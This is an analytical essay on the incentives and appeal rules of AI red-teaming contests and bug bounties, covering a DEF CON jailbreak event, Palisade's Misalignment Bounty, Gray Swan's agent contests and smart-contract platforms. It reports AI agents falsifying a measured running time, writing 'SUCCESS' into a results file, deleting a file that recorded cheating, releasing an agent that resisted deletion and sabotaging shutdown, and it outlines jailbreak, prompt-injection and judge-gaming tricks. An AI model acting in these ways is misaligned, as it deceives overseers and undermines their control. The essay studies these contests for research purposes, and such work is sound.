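| Target | OLMo, a language model, with a safety filter | AI agents in settings that entrants built | 22 models acting as agents in 44 scenarios |
| Participants | 495 | Not given | Almost 2,000 |
| Claims | 200 reports | 295 submissions | About 1.8 million attempts |
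| Money paid | $7,400 of $10,000 | $3,750 in nine awards | $171,800, shared by 161 people |
| Adjudicator | Staff of the developer and a partner | An AI model, then people at Palisade | Programs and AI models, with human review on appeal |

### A $50 award and a flood of jailbreaks

The target at DEF CON was OLMo, an openly published model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a filter meant to stop harmful requests and answers. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the event largely from the adjudicators' side. Many companies have never said what their models should do, but the organisers wrote documentation that made deliberately unachievable claims for OLMo, and participants had to show that the model fell short of them. A panel from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes judged whether each failure mattered, was supported by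 the evidence and contradicted the documentation.

Most participants tried to get past the filter, and many submitted a single prompt that had worked. The panel wanted evidence of systematic failure, since one bad output is a poor measure of how often a model fails. It sent most submissions back at the first stage of review, most often because they only gave another example of a known kind of failure.

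To keep people interested, the panel introduced two sizes of award during the first day: $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic failure. McGregor and colleagues write that the small award "opened the floodgates" to jailbreaks that people could mass-produce. At the end of that day, the panel stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks. After that, a jailbreak could earn only the $500 award, and only if it came with evidence of a more general failure.

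The award sizes explain the flood of small claims. The panel had offered $50 for a working prompt and $500 for a systematic case, so a person who could write a jailbreak in ten minutes could earn $500 from ten of them in under two hours. Building a systematic case made financial sense only if it took less time than that. People multiplied their claims, but the individual failures could be real, and nobody needed to act in bad faith.

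One participant, whom McGregor and colleagues call the "security engineer", went through every rule change. He began with single-prompt jailbreaks and was frustrated when the panel rejected them. He then earned several $50 awards for jailbreaks, and was frustrated again when the panel stopped giving them. After several discussions with the adjudicators, he produced systematic evidence, which won him two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus for the "greatest body of work". He earned $2,350 in total, almost a third of all the money paid at the event. The remaining $350 would be seven of the $50 awards.

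The panel believes that he would have given up without the early $50 payments, but would not have produced the stronger work if those payments had continued. This is a judgement about one person, and nobody can know what he would otherwise have done. If the panel is right, $350 in small awards kept him in the contest, and it valued his later work at $2,000. McGregor and colleagues recommend that developers keep some way of recognising single examples but set limits on it.

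The paper doesn't state how many reports earned money. Subtracting the $1,000 bonus from the $7,400 total leaves $6,400. If every other award was $50 or $500, the panel paid for between 20 and 110 of the 200 reports, a confirmed rate of 10% to 55%.

More worryingly, spot checks found several submissions in which the finder's own data contradicted their argument. The panel would have barred such people from a commercial programme. Some may have been bluffing, and others may have misread their results. McGregor and colleagues give no count and don't try to separate the two.

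The panel could make these checks because the contest software recorded every prompt and answer, so a participant couldn't hide refusals from an adjudicator who opened the log. But anyone could download OLMo, test prompts on a private computer and enter only the ones that worked. Rerunning those prompts would still have exposed the unreliable ones.

### When the developer is the judge

The DEF CON panel was judging its own organisations' work. While handling reports, its members discovered that WildGuard was set more permissively than they had expected. When it detected a harmful request, it instructed OLMo to refuse but did not block the answer, which made jailbreaks easier. Participants couldn't see this setting. A less generous payer could have dismissed many of their reports as the result of a faulty set-up.

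Another participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong. The documentation seemed to permit this use, although a separate document that the participants never received ruled it out. The panel added an explicit exclusion to the documentation. This was legitimate, because the event was meant to improve the documentation, and a clear warning might protect some users. It also took much less work than changing the model. A payer that defines flaws by its own stated intentions can eliminate some of them by narrowing the uses it says the model is intended for.

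The panel left $2,600 of the prize money unspent, so rejecting a report could save money, as in a standing bounty. But the account contains little evidence that the panel rejected good reports for this reason. Volunteers took the participants' side in discussions, and adjudicators sent reports back and helped participants strengthen them. These conversations took the place of a formal appeal and required a lot of work. McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to a small peer review and doubt that the event would have succeeded without this in-person help.

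### Paying for drama and spontaneity at once

*Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) explains that Palisade was looking for compelling examples of unintended AI behaviour to raise awareness of AI risks. Dramatic failures served that aim, so the danger was that Palisade would accept claims too readily, whereas a developer has reasons to reject embarrassing ones.

Each entrant submitted a prompt, a description and an isolated software environment. Palisade ran an AI agent, mainly using OpenAI's o3 model, in that environment, and an AI judge searched the records for misbehaviour. People then analysed all the examples and chose the winners. They gave one award of $1,000, three of $500 and five of $250.

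Only 3% of the submissions won a prize, but more may have shown real misbehaviour. Palisade rewarded the most compelling cases, and some of the other 286 may have shown misbehaviour that was real but dull or already familiar. The average payment was less than $13 per submission, for work that included building a software environment, which gave people much less reason to submit in bulk than $50 for a single prompt.

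Palisade published eight criteria, two of which are hard to satisfy together. "Spontaneous occurrence" meant that the misbehaviour should arise without contrived prompts, while "viral potential" meant that the scenario had to be interesting enough for people to share. Entrants can easily write a more dramatic scenario, but they can't make an agent misbehave spontaneously. The criteria also favoured threats that non-experts would grasp and stories that take two or three sentences to explain, which gave entrants further reason to stage the events.

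Turtayev and colleagues marked "nudges or suggestive phrasing" in red in the winning prompts, so they evidently did not think such wording disqualified an entry. One $500 entry openly pressured an agent by asking it to send unsuitable AI systems for destruction and threatening it with punishment if it failed. The entrant had scripted a second agent to resist deletion and offer help with an escape. After several failed attempts to destroy the second agent, the first agent released it.

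In five of the nine winning entries, the agent also had almost no chance of reaching its target honestly. This follows from the prompts and program output that Palisade published:

| Winning entry | What counted as success | Best honest result |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Audit ($500) | Flagging 5 to 7 suspicious transactions | 2 under the original definition |
| Performance Analyst ($500) | A score of at least 90 | 40, because the two programs it compared were almost equally fast |
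| System Maintenance Audit ($250) | At least 5 points out of 10 | 2, because the other 8 required writing in a forbidden folder |
| Two number-guessing entries ($250 each) | Finding one number in a million | About a 1 in 10,000 chance |

The number-guessing figure comes from the time limits. The agent had 20 commands of about five seconds each and had to wait a second after every guess, so it could make roughly 100 guesses. It learned only whether each guess was right, not whether it was too high or too low, so it could not narrow the range. The agent was also told in its prompt that stopping without success would count as failure and that judges generally didn't look at the logs.

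These agents still did things that would worry an employer. One changed a measured running time from 0.7 to 5.21 seconds to get a better score, and another wrote "SUCCESS" into the results file itself. They could have reported that they had missed the target, and real workplaces set impossible targets too. But the entries show how agents behave when they cannot succeed honestly, which is a narrower finding than the word "spontaneous" suggests.

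The $1,000 winning entry left the agent an honest way to succeed, so Palisade didn't simply give the most money to the most heavily staged scene. The agent had to solve a 255-move puzzle by hand, in batches of up to 25 moves, which would have taken only 11 of its 20 steps. Instead it wrote a program to generate the moves, which the prompt forbade. When the puzzle software detected this, the agent deleted the file that recorded the cheating.

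Entrants could refine a submission until it met the criteria, as Turtayev and colleagues acknowledge. They could also try many scenarios and submit only the best one without breaking a rule. Palisade didn't test variations of the prompts, and Turtayev and colleagues don't give a failure rate for any winner. They do give one for an earlier experiment that they cite, in which o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 7 of 100 runs.

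Palisade recorded no rule changes in response. It published the submissions, so outsiders can remove the suggestive wording, run the agents again and see what behavior remains. They can also look for good entries that Palisade rejected, which is a rare chance to check a payer's rejections.

### How Gray Swan divided $171,800

Gray Swan's contest asked people to make AI agents break rules in simulated jobs. One agent, for example, was a medical clerk with orders not to disclose other patients' records. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body known as UK AISI, sponsored the contest together with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The rules, in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, divided the money as follows:

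| Prize | Total | How people earned it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboards | $86,000 | Most successes, with ties broken by speed |
| Shared pools | $45,000 | An equal share for each success |
| First-break bonuses | $25,800 | $300 for being first to achieve every target in a weekly wave on one model |
| Needless refusals | $10,000 | $500 each for the 20 people who found the most harmless requests that agents refused |
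| Newcomers | $5,000 | $100 each for the first 50 new users to succeed |

About three quarters of the money therefore depended on the number of successes. To stop people from repeating themselves, Gray Swan counted only one success per person for each combination of model and target. It also banned automation and second accounts. It paid out winnings only once they reached $100, and smaller sums carried over to future contests.

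The limit on repetition affected the leading contestants. The top five each finished with exactly 924 successes, according to results Gray Swan (2025) published in May. Since 924 is 44 × 21, they had probably achieved every target on 21 models and had no further successes to count. Speed then decided their ranking, and their total winnings ranged from $3,659 to $9,262. Contestants at this level had a strong reason to submit quickly but none to submit duplicates.

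The prize money was fixed, so the organisers had little financial reason to reject valid entries. Gray Swan sells tools for testing and protecting AI systems, so a large number of successful attacks was good publicity. Any mistaken acceptances reduced the other contestants' winnings. In an example from the rules, 3,000 successes share a $15,000 pool and earn $5 each. If 300 of those were false, rejecting them would raise the payment for each of the other 2,700 to about $5.56.

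### Entries that fooled the judges

The contest's first verdict came from a program, a vote among three AI models, or both. A program could check whether an agent had taken a forbidden action, such as changing another user's records. The models handled targets that depended on the meaning of an answer.

Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, later read some of the successful entries by hand and found that some did not deserve to pass. They compare these false positives to "specification gaming", which means meeting the letter of a requirement while missing its purpose. One target was to make an agent write in French, which its instructions prohibited. A contestant had it repeat "week-end", a word used in French, 100 times, which was enough text to satisfy the judges.

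Another target was to make a sales agent knowingly overcharge for insulin. A contestant convinced the agent that the product was ten times as concentrated as usual, so ten times the price seemed fair. The agent made the forbidden sale, but without the intent the target required. In other cases, contestants supplied the forbidden content themselves in disguised form, and the agent only repeated it.

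These are the clearest inflated claims in any of the three records, though the contestants weren't necessarily dishonest. The contest invited them to find unusual inputs and gave them an instant verdict. A person who tried the French trick and saw it pass might reasonably have concluded that it was allowed. Zou and colleagues accept some of the blame because they did not foresee every borderline case when they wrote the criteria.

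They then used a stricter AI judge to select entries for a permanent test set. Its instructions ruled out disguised content that the user had supplied and agents that had been misled about the facts, which would exclude two of the three kinds of false positive. They also required a low score in unclear cases. This change was a response to gaming, but it came after the contest, and Zou and colleagues don't report that anyone lost a prize.

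The size of the test set gives a rough idea of how serious the problem was. The set included up to five entries for each pairing of a model and a target, so it could hold at most 4,840. It held 4,700. Nearly every pairing must therefore have produced several entries that satisfied the stricter judge, so false positives can't explain the finding that every model was vulnerable. They could still make up a large share of the 62,000 counted successes, because a pairing needed only five valid entries to fill its places in the set, however many of its other entries were false positives.

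### Who heard the appeals

Zou and colleagues mention human adjudicators in their main text and appeals to an AI model in an appendix. These were successive stages of appeal. If the automatic judges rejected an entry, the contestant could appeal to a stronger reasoning model, up to a daily limit. If that appeal failed, the contestant could ask for a person to review the entry.

UK AISI handled all the manual appeals, according to Gray Swan. The rules also named the US AI Safety Institute, but it joined late. Gray Swan (2025) announced it as a co-judge on 2 April, four days before the contest ended. UK AISI had no model in the contest, and its verdicts didn't change the total prize money. It was therefore more independent than the DEF CON panel or Palisade, although it was also a sponsor.

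A successful appeal could be worth much more than a single success. Gray Swan kept the original submission time when a person overturned a rejection, so a contestant who had seemed to finish second could move into first and win the $300 bonus. It asked contestants to wait for final confirmation of each wave's prizes. Keeping the original time protected contestants from losing a race through a judge's mistake, but it also gave those who narrowly missed a bonus a reason to contest any rejection.

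Contestants could appeal a wrongful rejection, but the published procedure gave nobody a way to challenge a rival's wrongful acceptance, so appeals could only add to the number of successes. Rivals would have had trouble spotting a wrongful acceptance anyway, because contestants had to keep their entries private until 30 days after the contest.

### What Gray Swan's later contests added

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later three-week contest with a $40,000 prize pool, 13 models and 464 participants. Unlike the first contest, this one has a figure for how many entries people submitted for judging. Contestants tried an attack, saw how the agent responded, and then decided whether to ask for a verdict.

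| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 271,588 | |
| Submissions for judging | 67,634 | 25% |
| Successes | 8,648 | 13% |

The judges rejected about seven of every eight submissions, even though contestants had already seen the agents' responses. Some contestants probably misunderstood the criteria, which usually required the agent both to carry out the attack and to hide it from its user. Others may have submitted attempts as a quick way to check whether they had succeeded. Reviewing submissions by hand when only 13% are confirmed would exhaust a small team of volunteers, as the curl maintainers found at similar rates, but automatic judges can handle them with little human work.

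Dziemian and colleagues also changed the AI judge so that it scored the agent's response without seeing the text the attacker had inserted. This makes it harder for a contestant to influence the judge directly, but it hides whether the contestant supplied the forbidden content, which was one of the problems in 2025. For most scenarios, a separate program checked that the agent had taken the harmful action, so a persuasive answer alone was not enough.

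Each entry got only one official test. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a sample of successful attacks on the same models, many failed, although at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. An attack that worked once by luck could therefore earn as much as a reliable one. The published counts also excluded exact copies of an attack on the same model and scenario but included slightly altered ones.

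Gray Swan has continued to run contests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists further rounds through August 2026 and a new three-week bounty for attacks on agents in realistic software. In October, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reported a new challenge with $300,000 in prizes, which Gray Swan's *Latest News* presents as the largest pool yet. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* now counts 19 contests and 8.5 million conversations. That would be enough data to compare payout rules if the company published each contest's verdicts and appeals.

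### Figures that none of the three published

The three events give much better evidence that people followed the rewards than that they lied. The DEF CON panel paid for single jailbreaks and received many of them. Palisade asked for drama and gave several awards to staged scenes. Gray Swan's automatic judges accepted some entries that met the wording of a target but missed its point. Participants may have made things up in the DEF CON reports whose data contradicted their arguments, but careless work could also explain the contradictions.

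All three organisers kept records of what the AI systems did, which made it difficult to invent a failure but did less to prevent people from exaggerating a real one.

The accounts contain almost nothing about prolonged disputes. None of the three organisers published the number of appeals or contested verdicts, the share that succeeded, or the time adjudicators spent on them. They also did not report how often two adjudicators disagreed about the same claim, or how many accepted claims later proved false. Without these figures, nobody can tell whether the daily limit on appeals stopped frivolous ones, prevented good ones or made no difference.

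Knowing how many entries reached UK AISI in Gray Swan's contest, and how many of those it accepted, would help readers judge the contestants' complaints. If UK AISI accepted half, the automatic judges were rejecting many valid entries and contestants were right to complain. If it accepted one in fifty, most appeals were probably weak. Gray Swan could publish both numbers without revealing any attacks.

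## When contesting a verdict pays

When an adjudicator rejects a report or lowers its severity, the finder can appeal. Let p be the chance that the appeal succeeds and G the money the finder gains if it does. The appeal also costs k in time, and the finder may have to put up a deposit s, which is lost if the appeal fails. On average, appealing pays when

p × G − (1 − p) × s − k > 0

Moving the terms that contain p to one side gives p × (G + s) > s + k, so the finder should appeal when

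p > (s + k) / (G + s)

If winning is worth $2,000 and the appeal takes $20 worth of time, the deposit makes a large difference:

| Deposit | Calculation | Chance of winning needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 / 2,000 | 1% |
| $250 | 270 / 2,250 | 12% |
| $1,000 | 1,020 / 3,000 | 34% |

Without a deposit, it makes financial sense to appeal almost every rejection, including fair ones. An AI tool that drafts the appeal lowers k further. The finder's calculation leaves out the adjudicator's time because the finder doesn't pay for it.

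### Which finders a deposit deters

A deposit deters finders who expect to lose, including some who have found a real flaw. Suppose a finder knows that a jailbreak works but has seen the adjudicator grant only three in ten valid appeals. With a 30% chance of winning, this finder would appeal if the deposit were $250 but not if it were $1,000. The larger deposit would also deter someone who had invented the claim.

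The range of useful deposits depends on the adjudicator's accuracy. If the adjudicator grants 30% of good appeals and 10% of bad ones, any deposit between about $200 and $830 deters only the bad ones. If the figures are 90% and 5%, the range is about $84 to $17,800. If the adjudicator grants both at the same rate, no deposit can deter bad appeals without also deterring good ones.

This is a problem for jailbreaks because judges often disagree about harm. In the study where two people agreed on 76% of outputs, a fresh judge would accept about 24% of the claims the first judge rejected, assuming each judge called half of the outputs harmful. A finder could therefore profit from appealing a typical rejection with no new argument, despite a $250 deposit. Requiring two of three fresh judges to accept the claim would cut the chance of success to about 15% if they judged independently, which is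 still above 12%.

A fixed deposit also deters small claims much more than large ones. If GitHub charged $1,000 to appeal over its lowest public bounty of $250, a finder would need an 82% chance of winning to break even. If Microsoft charged the same for an appeal over the $15,000 gap between Moderate and Important, a 6% chance would be enough. If the deposit were instead one eighth of the disputed sum, the break-even chance would be about 11% for any claim large enough to make the time cost negligible.

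Averages also don't show whether the finder can afford to lose. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* reports annual bounty income for 115 finders in its larger survey, and 33 of them earned less than $1,000. Losing a $1,000 deposit on one failed appeal would cost those 33 more than a year's bounties.

### When the payer starts the dispute

A payer that rejects a valid $2,000 report saves $2,000 unless the finder appeals and wins. If half of such finders appeal and 80% of them win, the payer pays 40% of the time and saves an average of $1,200 per wrongful rejection. It would take a $3,000 penalty for each appeal the payer loses, on top of the bounty, to cancel that gain. Requiring a deposit to deter frivolous appeals can make wrongful rejections more profitable. If the deposit reduced the share of these finders who appeal to a fifth, the average saving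 would rise to $1,680.

Other forms of bad faith are harder to contest. Downgrading a flaw saves the payer only part of the bounty, but severity is a matter of judgement, so the finder has less chance of proving the payer wrong. A payer that calls a report a duplicate may hold the only evidence of whether an earlier report exists. Quietly fixing the flaw removes the finder's evidence, because the attack no longer works when a second adjudicator tries it. An AI developer can do this by updating the model, so a record of the exact version and its original responses is important to the finder.

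The researchers on *Bug Hunters' Perspectives* asked finders about such disputes in three studies. In the first, in 2019, 56 finders listed what mattered to them. In the second, 159 finders rated the 54 factors that emerged, including 16 challenges. The third was a set of 24 interviews. These were the five highest-ranked challenges:

| Challenge | Finders who listed it (of 56) | Weight in the ratings |
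|---|---|---|
| Slow or missing replies | 30 | 0.130 |
| Disappointing responses, such as a downgraded severity | 26 | 0.120 |
| Unclear scope | 3 | 0.082 |
| Poor platform support, including mediation | 1 | 0.079 |
| Too many reports marked as duplicates | 4 | 0.078 |

The weights come from a statistical model of how finders rated each pair of challenges. Dividing one challenge's weight by the pair's combined weight gives the estimated chance that a finder considers that challenge the worse of the two. For slow replies compared with duplicates, that chance is 0.130/0.208, or 62.5%.

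Sixteen of the 24 interviewees recalled disagreeing with a company's evaluation of a flaw. Eight said that company staff made mistakes because they misunderstood reports, and five suspected companies of tricking finders to avoid paying. One of the five described a pattern in which a company gets the information it needs, marks the report as needing more, fixes the flaw, lowers the severity and then stops answering.

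That sequence could be bad faith, but it might also come from an overworked team reassessing the flaw. The researchers interviewed only finders, so the companies had no chance to explain. Each interviewee also discussed only some of the topics, so these counts don't show how common the problems are. Nine interviewees partly blamed finders, and one admitted sometimes forgetting to read a programme's full scope.

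Still, the interviews suggest that payers cause some of the prolonged disputes they complain about. Five interviewees described companies that never answered. One said some programmes close valid reports without giving a reason and then ignore the finder's comments. A finder in that position has to write again or give up, and a third message about a closed report can look to the company like badgering.

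Two finders said in interviews that they might not report a possible flaw if they expected a dispute about scope. Another said that exploiting flaws becomes more attractive when a programme is frustrating. A company that counted only appeals would miss flaws that went unreported or were exploited for these reasons.

### Mediation without the power to decide

Finders on platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd can ask the platform to mediate. Asking takes little effort, but the platform generally can't override the company's final assessment, so the finder wins only if the company changes its mind.

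In the interviews, eight opinions of mediation were negative and five were positive. The finders who liked it said that mediators helped explain technical points to a company's staff. Four finders thought that platforms favour the companies that pay them, and two had asked for mediation and received no response. In the first survey, 13 of the 56 finders listed mediation as a useful feature, but in the second it ranked ninth of 13 platform features. Akgul and colleagues suggest that platforms publish mediation outcomes and consider insurance that pays finders when a company rejects the result.

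Immunefi runs bounties for smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. According to Immunefi's *Mediation*, its assessment of a disputed report is also a non-binding recommendation, and a project can pay less if it gives a valid justification. Immunefi prohibits finders and projects from abusing mediation requests. It also prohibits projects from using the "no fix, no pay" rule to avoid a bounty and then quietly fixing the flaw without paying in full. This ban is easier to enforce than it would be for a private AI model because outsiders can often see when a smart contract's code changes.

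A finder who loses can complain publicly, but that has risks too. Cointelegraph's *Immunefi suspends TrustSec amid bug bounty dispute* describes how the security firm Trust Security reported what it considered a critical flaw that could let someone steal funds. The project called the report out of scope. After the firm publicly accused Immunefi of unjustly denying it a bounty, Immunefi suspended it for 90 days. For a professional finder, a suspension that long could cost more than any of the deposits in the first table.

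### What it costs to appeal on smart-contract platforms

Platforms that check smart contracts have tried various ways of charging for appeals, several of which are no longer in use. Some platforms run bounties, and some have run audit contests, in which people compete to find flaws in a project's code. Code4rena announced in May 2026 that it would close, according to CoinEx, and Sherlock has replaced its audit contests with a service called Audit Engine, though it still runs bounties.

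Cantina deducts $100 from a finder's future competition earnings for an invalid appeal. Code4rena once required a $400 deposit for an appeal over a bounty and $1,200 for a final appeal to three judges. Under Sherlock's *Dispute Resolution* rules, either side can pay $1,000 to take a bounty verdict to a seven-member committee. Either can then pay about $15,000 to take it to the UMA Optimistic Oracle, a blockchain-based system that the prediction market Polymarket also uses to settle disputes. Applying the appeal rule to a $2,000 gain and $20 of time gives these thresholds:

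| Appeal | Cost of losing, besides time | Chance of winning needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cantina | $100 | 6% |
| Code4rena, first appeal | $400 | 18% |
| Code4rena, final appeal | $1,200 | 38% |
| Sherlock, committee | $1,000 | 51% |
| Sherlock, UMA | About $15,000 | Never worthwhile |

The Sherlock figures assume that winners don't get the fee back, because Sherlock's rules provide for no refund. The threshold is then (s + k)/G, so the committee's $1,000 fee deters more people than a $1,000 deposit would. A finder with an even chance of winning would need more than $30,000 at stake to justify going to UMA. That minimum may suit smart contracts that hold millions of dollars, but it would rule out any dispute over OpenAI's top safety reward of $7,500.

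Cantina's penalty requires no money up front, so a finder with little cash can still appeal. But someone who doesn't plan to enter another competition loses nothing by making a hopeless appeal.

Code4rena's old bounty rules also required the payer to cover the $400 fee if the finder won, and the finder got the deposit back. If the payer hadn't answered the original report within seven days, the finder could appeal and the payer had to put up $1,000. But the $400 fee was too small to make wrongful rejections unprofitable. If the payer loses 40% of the time, as assumed earlier, the fee would cost an average of $160 per wrongful rejection, against a saving of $1,200.

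The later rules, in Code4rena's *Bounties*, favored payers much more. Payers who didn't respond had previously risked a $1,000 charge. Under the later rules, if a payer didn't respond within 14 days, the report closed by default at no charge, and Code4rena appointed an appeal judge only with the payer's permission.

Other platforms have relied on reputation or limits on discussion. In its audit contests, Sherlock gave finders 24 hours to challenge a verdict and deducted a fixed amount of "signal", its reputation score, from those who did. Under Sherlock's *Discussion* rules, the deduction was non-refundable and each person could normally comment only once per issue. Code4rena took no deposit in contests that started on or after 9 January 2026. Its *Post-judging QA (PJQA)* rules instead allowed comments for 48 hours, with a limit that depended on the finder's reputation, and said that people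 who kept arguing could have their commenting privileges suspended.

Such limits stop finders from prolonging a dispute but don't charge them for starting one. Code4rena also refused new evidence at this stage, which encourages finders to check their work before reporting it. But this rule would work poorly for AI failures that occur only some of the time. If a payer rejects a jailbreak after ten failed attempts to reproduce it, the finder's best answer may be a log of 300 new attempts.

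None of these rules comes with figures on how often appeals succeed, but Sherlock's formula for paying judges hints at the rate it expected. Under Sherlock's *The Lead Judge's Role*, the Lead Judge, who decided a contest's preliminary results, lost a share of pay equal to ten times the ratio of successful appeals to submitted issues. Sherlock's hypothetical examples have two successful appeals among 200 issues and three among 300, or 1% in both cases.

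### Paying for a flaw and paying for a won argument

When a finder wins an appeal, the bounty pays for the flaw, and returning the finder's deposit doesn't change that. Any extra reward for winning pays for the argument. An extra reward of R lowers the threshold to (s + k)/(G + R + s). In the first example, an extra $1,000 would lower the threshold from 12% to about 8%.

In a contest with a shared prize pool, finders can profit by successfully challenging other people's reports. If ten equally valuable findings share $50,000 and the judge rejects one, someone who holds three of the others gains about $1,667 without finding anything new. CodeHawks, an audit contest platform run by the security company Cyfrin, lets finders challenge rivals' reports only if they have earned at least $200 in its contests and at least a fifth of their submissions were valid. Cyfrin's *What are Appeals?* explains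 the earnings requirement as a way to prevent manipulation and low-quality challenges. Finders can always appeal verdicts on their own reports. Gray Swan's published appeals process prevented such attacks by not letting finders challenge a rival's success.

Rewarding successful challenges can reduce or increase the number of wrong verdicts, depending on which verdicts people challenge. Suppose an adjudicator has rejected 1,000 reports, 50 of them wrongly, and an appeal judge reverses 80% of the wrong rejections and 5% of the sound ones. If finders appeal everything, the judge corrects 40 mistakes but also accepts about 48 bad reports. The number of wrong verdicts rises from 50 to about 58, even though the appeal judge is right most of the time.

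If finders appeal only 40 of the rejections, half of them wrong, the judge corrects 16 mistakes and makes one new one. A deposit can encourage finders to be this selective. If they appeal everything, each appeal has about a 9% chance of success, too low to justify a $250 deposit when $2,000 is at stake. The selected appeals succeed about 43% of the time, so they are still worthwhile. A $1,000 bonus for winning counteracts the deposit because it lowers the break-even success rate below 9%, so appealing everything pays again.

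Under Sherlock's former *Real-Time Judging* rules, participants voted on whether a report was valid and how severe the flaw was, gaining signal if they were right and losing it if they were wrong. The reward for voting for an outcome fell as more people voted for it, which discouraged participants from copying the majority and gave them a reason to look for mistakes.

It could also reward judges for voting against their own opinion. Suppose a correct vote with the majority earns 2 points, a correct vote against it earns 10, and a wrong vote loses 2. A judge who thinks the majority has a 70% chance of being right expects to gain 0.8 points by agreeing and 1.6 by disagreeing. Disagreeing earns more on average whenever the majority has more than a 25% chance of being wrong. These numbers are illustrative, but any large enough gap between the two rewards has the same effect. Split votes also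 made a report harder to settle, because Sherlock required more signal to finalise a controversial verdict.

### Who pays the judge

An adjudicator outside the payer's company doesn't save money by rejecting a report, but may have other financial interests. Sherlock acknowledges that its staff may be biased because the platform makes money only if a bounty is paid. Such a bias would favour finders. The interviewees who distrusted mediation suspected the opposite bias, because companies pay platforms to host their programmes. How a platform makes money therefore affects which side has more reason to worry about bias.

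Independent judges are especially important when a contest's prize money can go back to the payer. Zellic, which bought Code4rena in 2024, described a standard contract that made 96% of the prize pool refundable if no flaw was rated High or Medium. With a $50,000 pool, if the only flaw rated above Low was a Medium, downgrading it to Low would save the payer $48,000. Downgrading one of two Medium flaws would save nothing. The payer can therefore have a strong reason to contest a single rating, even though the prize pool looks fixed. Code4rena required judges to give up any awards for their own findings in a contest they judged, and senior staff reviewed the judges' decisions.

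If mediation on Immunefi fails and the project has agreed to arbitration, either side can take the dispute to the London Chamber of Arbitration and Mediation (LCAM), according to Tech.eu's *The bug-bounty court bringing order to DeFi* (2025). The arbitrator's ruling is legally binding. Greenberg Traurig (2025), a law firm that worked on the rules, notes that the winner can enforce it through Immunefi's payment system or in the 172 countries that have joined the New York Convention on arbitration. A payer would therefore find a ruling much harder to ignore than a mediator's recommendation.

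LCAM starts a case only after it receives the fee. For claims above £1 million, the fee is £10,000 for up to 40 hours of the arbitrator's work, plus £150 for registration, according to Clifford Chance's *LCAM launches Blockchain Expedited Arbitration Rules* (2025). The arbitrator can also appoint an expert at the expense of the claimant, who is the finder. The basic fees are about 1% of a £1 million claim, even if the finder never recovers them. But at £250 an hour, ten hours of arbitration would cost more than a $2,000 bounty. Most disputes over AI bounties would need a cheaper process, or a payer willing to fund this one.

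Projects also choose whether to accept arbitration, and Immunefi encourages them to do so with a badge and a better position in its listings. A project that intends to reject good reports has little reason to accept. The badge may therefore help finders choose which projects to trust, but it doesn't help those already in dispute with a project that declined arbitration.

Judges who earn a fee for each appeal have a reason to want more appeals. In Code4rena's *Supreme Court decisions fall 2023* (2023), senior judges proposed that finders pay $500 to appeal a contest verdict to a new panel of three. If the panel found no mistake, its members would share $300 and the original judge would receive the other $200. If all three found a mistake, the original judge would lose $300. If only two did, the finder would get the fee back and the project would pay the panel.

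If 70% of appeals fail and 10% end in a unanimous reversal, the original judge would gain an average of $110 per appeal. A judge could exploit this by issuing harsh but defensible verdicts with little explanation, which would provoke appeals that usually fail. The proposal acknowledged that judges could gain from abuse of appeals. Panel members would earn $100 per ruling whichever side won, so they would have no direct reason to favour either. But they would earn nothing if finders stopped appealing, and a finder with $2,000 at stake and a $500 deposit needs about a 21% chance of success to make an appeal worthwhile. A panel that wanted steady work would have to let at least that share of appeals succeed, whatever their merits.

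Penalising judges for mistakes encourages careful first verdicts, but it also gives them a reason not to admit a mistake afterwards. Under Sherlock's formula, each successful appeal in a contest with 200 issues cost the Lead Judge 5% of base pay. Sherlock reduced the risk by making the final decisions itself and paying the judge up to 10% extra for being helpful during appeals. Sherlock's *Judging* describes a later version in which the Lead Judge reviewed the challenged verdicts and a Sherlock supervisor overturned only those that were clearly wrong. If Sherlock had kept the old penalty under that procedure, judges would have had a financial reason to reject valid appeals against their own verdicts.

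## How contest scoring rewards copying, splitting or accuracy

How much a finder gains by reporting one flaw as several depends on the payout rule. Suppose an AI agent obeys instructions hidden in any file it opens. A finder can report this as five findings with the same cause, one each for PDFs, spreadsheets, emails, calendar entries and images. The reward is $1,000, and either one person finds the flaw or four people find it independently.

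| Payout rule | One finder, one report | One finder, five reports | Four finders, one report each | Four finders, five reports each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 for every accepted report | $1,000 | $5,000 | $1,000 each | $5,000 each |
| $1,000 for the first finder only | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 for the fastest | $1,000 for the fastest |
| $1,000 shared by everyone who finds the flaw | $1,000 | $1,000 | $250 each | $250 each |

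The figures for the first-finder and shared rules assume that the adjudicator recognises the common cause.

When a contest pays $1,000 for every accepted report, a finder who splits one flaw into five reports earns $5,000 instead of $1,000. If three friends submit copies of those reports and all are accepted, the group earns $20,000.

Paying only the first finder means a group gains nothing by copying reports among its members, because the total stays at $1,000, but it rewards rushing. Four equally fast finders would each earn $250 on average, so one who could be sure of coming first by skipping a day of checks would gain $750. If the adjudicator misses the common cause, splitting becomes profitable again. A finder who reports only the PDF version then leaves $4,000 for rivals, so even someone who would rather file one report has a reason to file all five.

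Splitting a $1,000 reward equally among four finders removes the rush to file first, since a finder who spends another week checking still gets $250. But it also rewards finders for recruiting others. If one of the four tells a friend, who also files, each of the five receives $200 and the pair collect $400 instead of $250. A finder could collect the same $400 alone by opening a second account under a false name. The organiser must also divide the money by person rather than by report, or a finder who files five of eight reports takes $625.

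### A contest in which repairs identified duplicates

Researchers at the University of Maryland tried shared points in a programming contest. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Parker, Hicks and colleagues, 2019) describes three rounds held in 2015 and 2016, each with three phases of about two weeks. Teams first built a program to a specification, such as a secure log for an art gallery or the software for a cash machine and its bank. They then attacked one another's programs and finally repaired their own.

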